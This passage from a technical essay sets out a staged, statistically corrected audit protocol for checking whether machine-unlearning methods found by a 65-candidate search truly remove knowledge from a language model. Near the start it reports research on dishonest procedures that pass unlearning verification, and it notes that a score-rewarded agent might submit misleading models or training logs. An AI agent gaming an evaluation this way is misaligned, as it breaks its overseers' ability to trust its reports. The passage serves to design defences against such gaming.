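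Checks that the developer ran the right steps can fail too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, examined two such checks for data owners. Owners can plant marked examples in their data and see whether the marks still affect the model after deletion, or they can reproduce the developer's logged training steps. The researchers designed dishonest procedures that pass both checks and still preserve information from the deleted data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, also treats the developer's honesty as the central difficulty.

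An agent rewarded for a high score is in a similar position to a dishonest company. An evaluator should run the approved code itself, with random seeds and batches that the agent didn't choose, rather than accept the agent's finished model or training log as proof.

### A protocol for 65 candidates

The following protocol applies these arrangements to a search the size of EvoMU's. Its thresholds are judgments and should be fixed in advance.

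First, the developer calibrates every test on the known cases and divides the facts among the stages so that no two stages share any. Some facts should be invented, with a reference model for each forget set. Others should come from pretraining, with questions about events after the training data ends as the control.

| Stage | Candidates | What the evaluator scores | What the search learns |
|---|---|---|---|
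| Search | 65 | Match to the reference model on ordinary scores, rewording and compression, plus the ability gate | Summary scores |
| Screen | 8 | Three re-runs with new seeds and forget sets, each with a small retraining test | Nothing |
| Final audit | At most 3 | Retraining on raw text and optimized prompts, on both kinds of fact | Nothing |

The search stage forwards the eight best candidates that clear the gate, because taking only the top one would rely too much on small differences. When Blum and Hardt compared a competition's leading entry with the next nine on fresh data, only those ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader after correction for multiple tests. For two behaviours, Chen and colleagues found that methods from the middle of the leaderboard did almost as well as the winners in the final audit, though they compared only four methods per behaviour.

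In the screen, a candidate passes a re-run if, after retraining, its accuracy on 157 held-out questions is less than 10 points above the reference model's. If the reference model scores about 30%, a candidate that has really removed the knowledge passes all three re-runs about 92% of the time, one whose true accuracy is 10 points above the reference model's passes all three one time in eight, and one 20 points above almost never does. If more than three candidates pass, the evaluator keeps the three with the best scores from the search stage. If none passes, the search returns nothing.

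The null hypothesis in the final audit is that recoverable knowledge remains, meaning an excess of at least 10 points over the reference model. A candidate passes only if there is significant evidence against this. With three finalists, the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by three, so each test uses a threshold of 1.67%. The divisor is three rather than 65 because the audit uses facts that played no part in selecting the finalists.

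For an 80% chance of passing a candidate that matches the reference model, the number of held-out questions for each model is

$$n = \frac{(2.128 + 0.842)^2 \times 2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.10^2} \approx 370$$

Sending all 65 candidates straight to the audit would raise this to about 675, because the stricter threshold replaces 2.128 with 3.168.

Each finalist must pass four tests, two on each kind of fact. Requiring all four passes needs no further correction for multiple testing, since extra tests can't make a suppressor more likely to pass. But they do make good candidates more likely to fail by chance. If a true remover had an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it would pass all four only 41% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 590 questions per test. Deeb and Roger's cleaned version of WMDP has only 785 questions, so one audit would use most of them.

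Each finalist also needs the frozen-layer control suggested earlier for JensUn. If retraining doesn't recover the frozen facts, passing the audit is uninformative. Based on the earlier compute estimates, unlearning and retraining would take roughly 650 GPU-hours including the controls, about a twelfth of the time needed to run the large set of attacks on all 65 candidates.

The outcome determines what the developer may claim:

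| Outcome | Wording that the evidence permits |
|---|---|
| The tests misjudge a known case | "The tests were not valid, and we draw no conclusion about removal." |
| No candidate passes the screen | "The search found methods that improve ordinary scores, but none passed our retraining screen." |
| A candidate passes the screen but fails the audit | "The method resists the retraining in our screen. It did not meet our standard for removal." |
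| A finalist passes the audit but retraining fails to recover the control facts | "The method resists our attacks. We cannot tell whether it removes knowledge." |
| A finalist passes only on invented facts, with a valid control | "For facts learned in fine-tuning, we found less than 10 points of excess recovery under the listed attacks. We do not claim this for facts learned in pretraining." |
| A finalist passes every test, with a valid control | "Under the listed attacks, we found less than 10 points of excess recovery for both kinds of fact. This is consistent with removal but does not prove it." |

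If the audit recovers significantly more knowledge from the unlearned model than from the reference model, the developer can also report that the method suppresses knowledge. If the method fails without a significant difference, the failure may only mean that the test had too few questions.

The developer should accompany any of these statements with the number of candidates, finalists and audits. If a failed audit leads to another round of search, the next audit needs new facts and a correction that counts the finalists from every round. Five rounds of three finalists would lower the threshold for each test to 0.33%.
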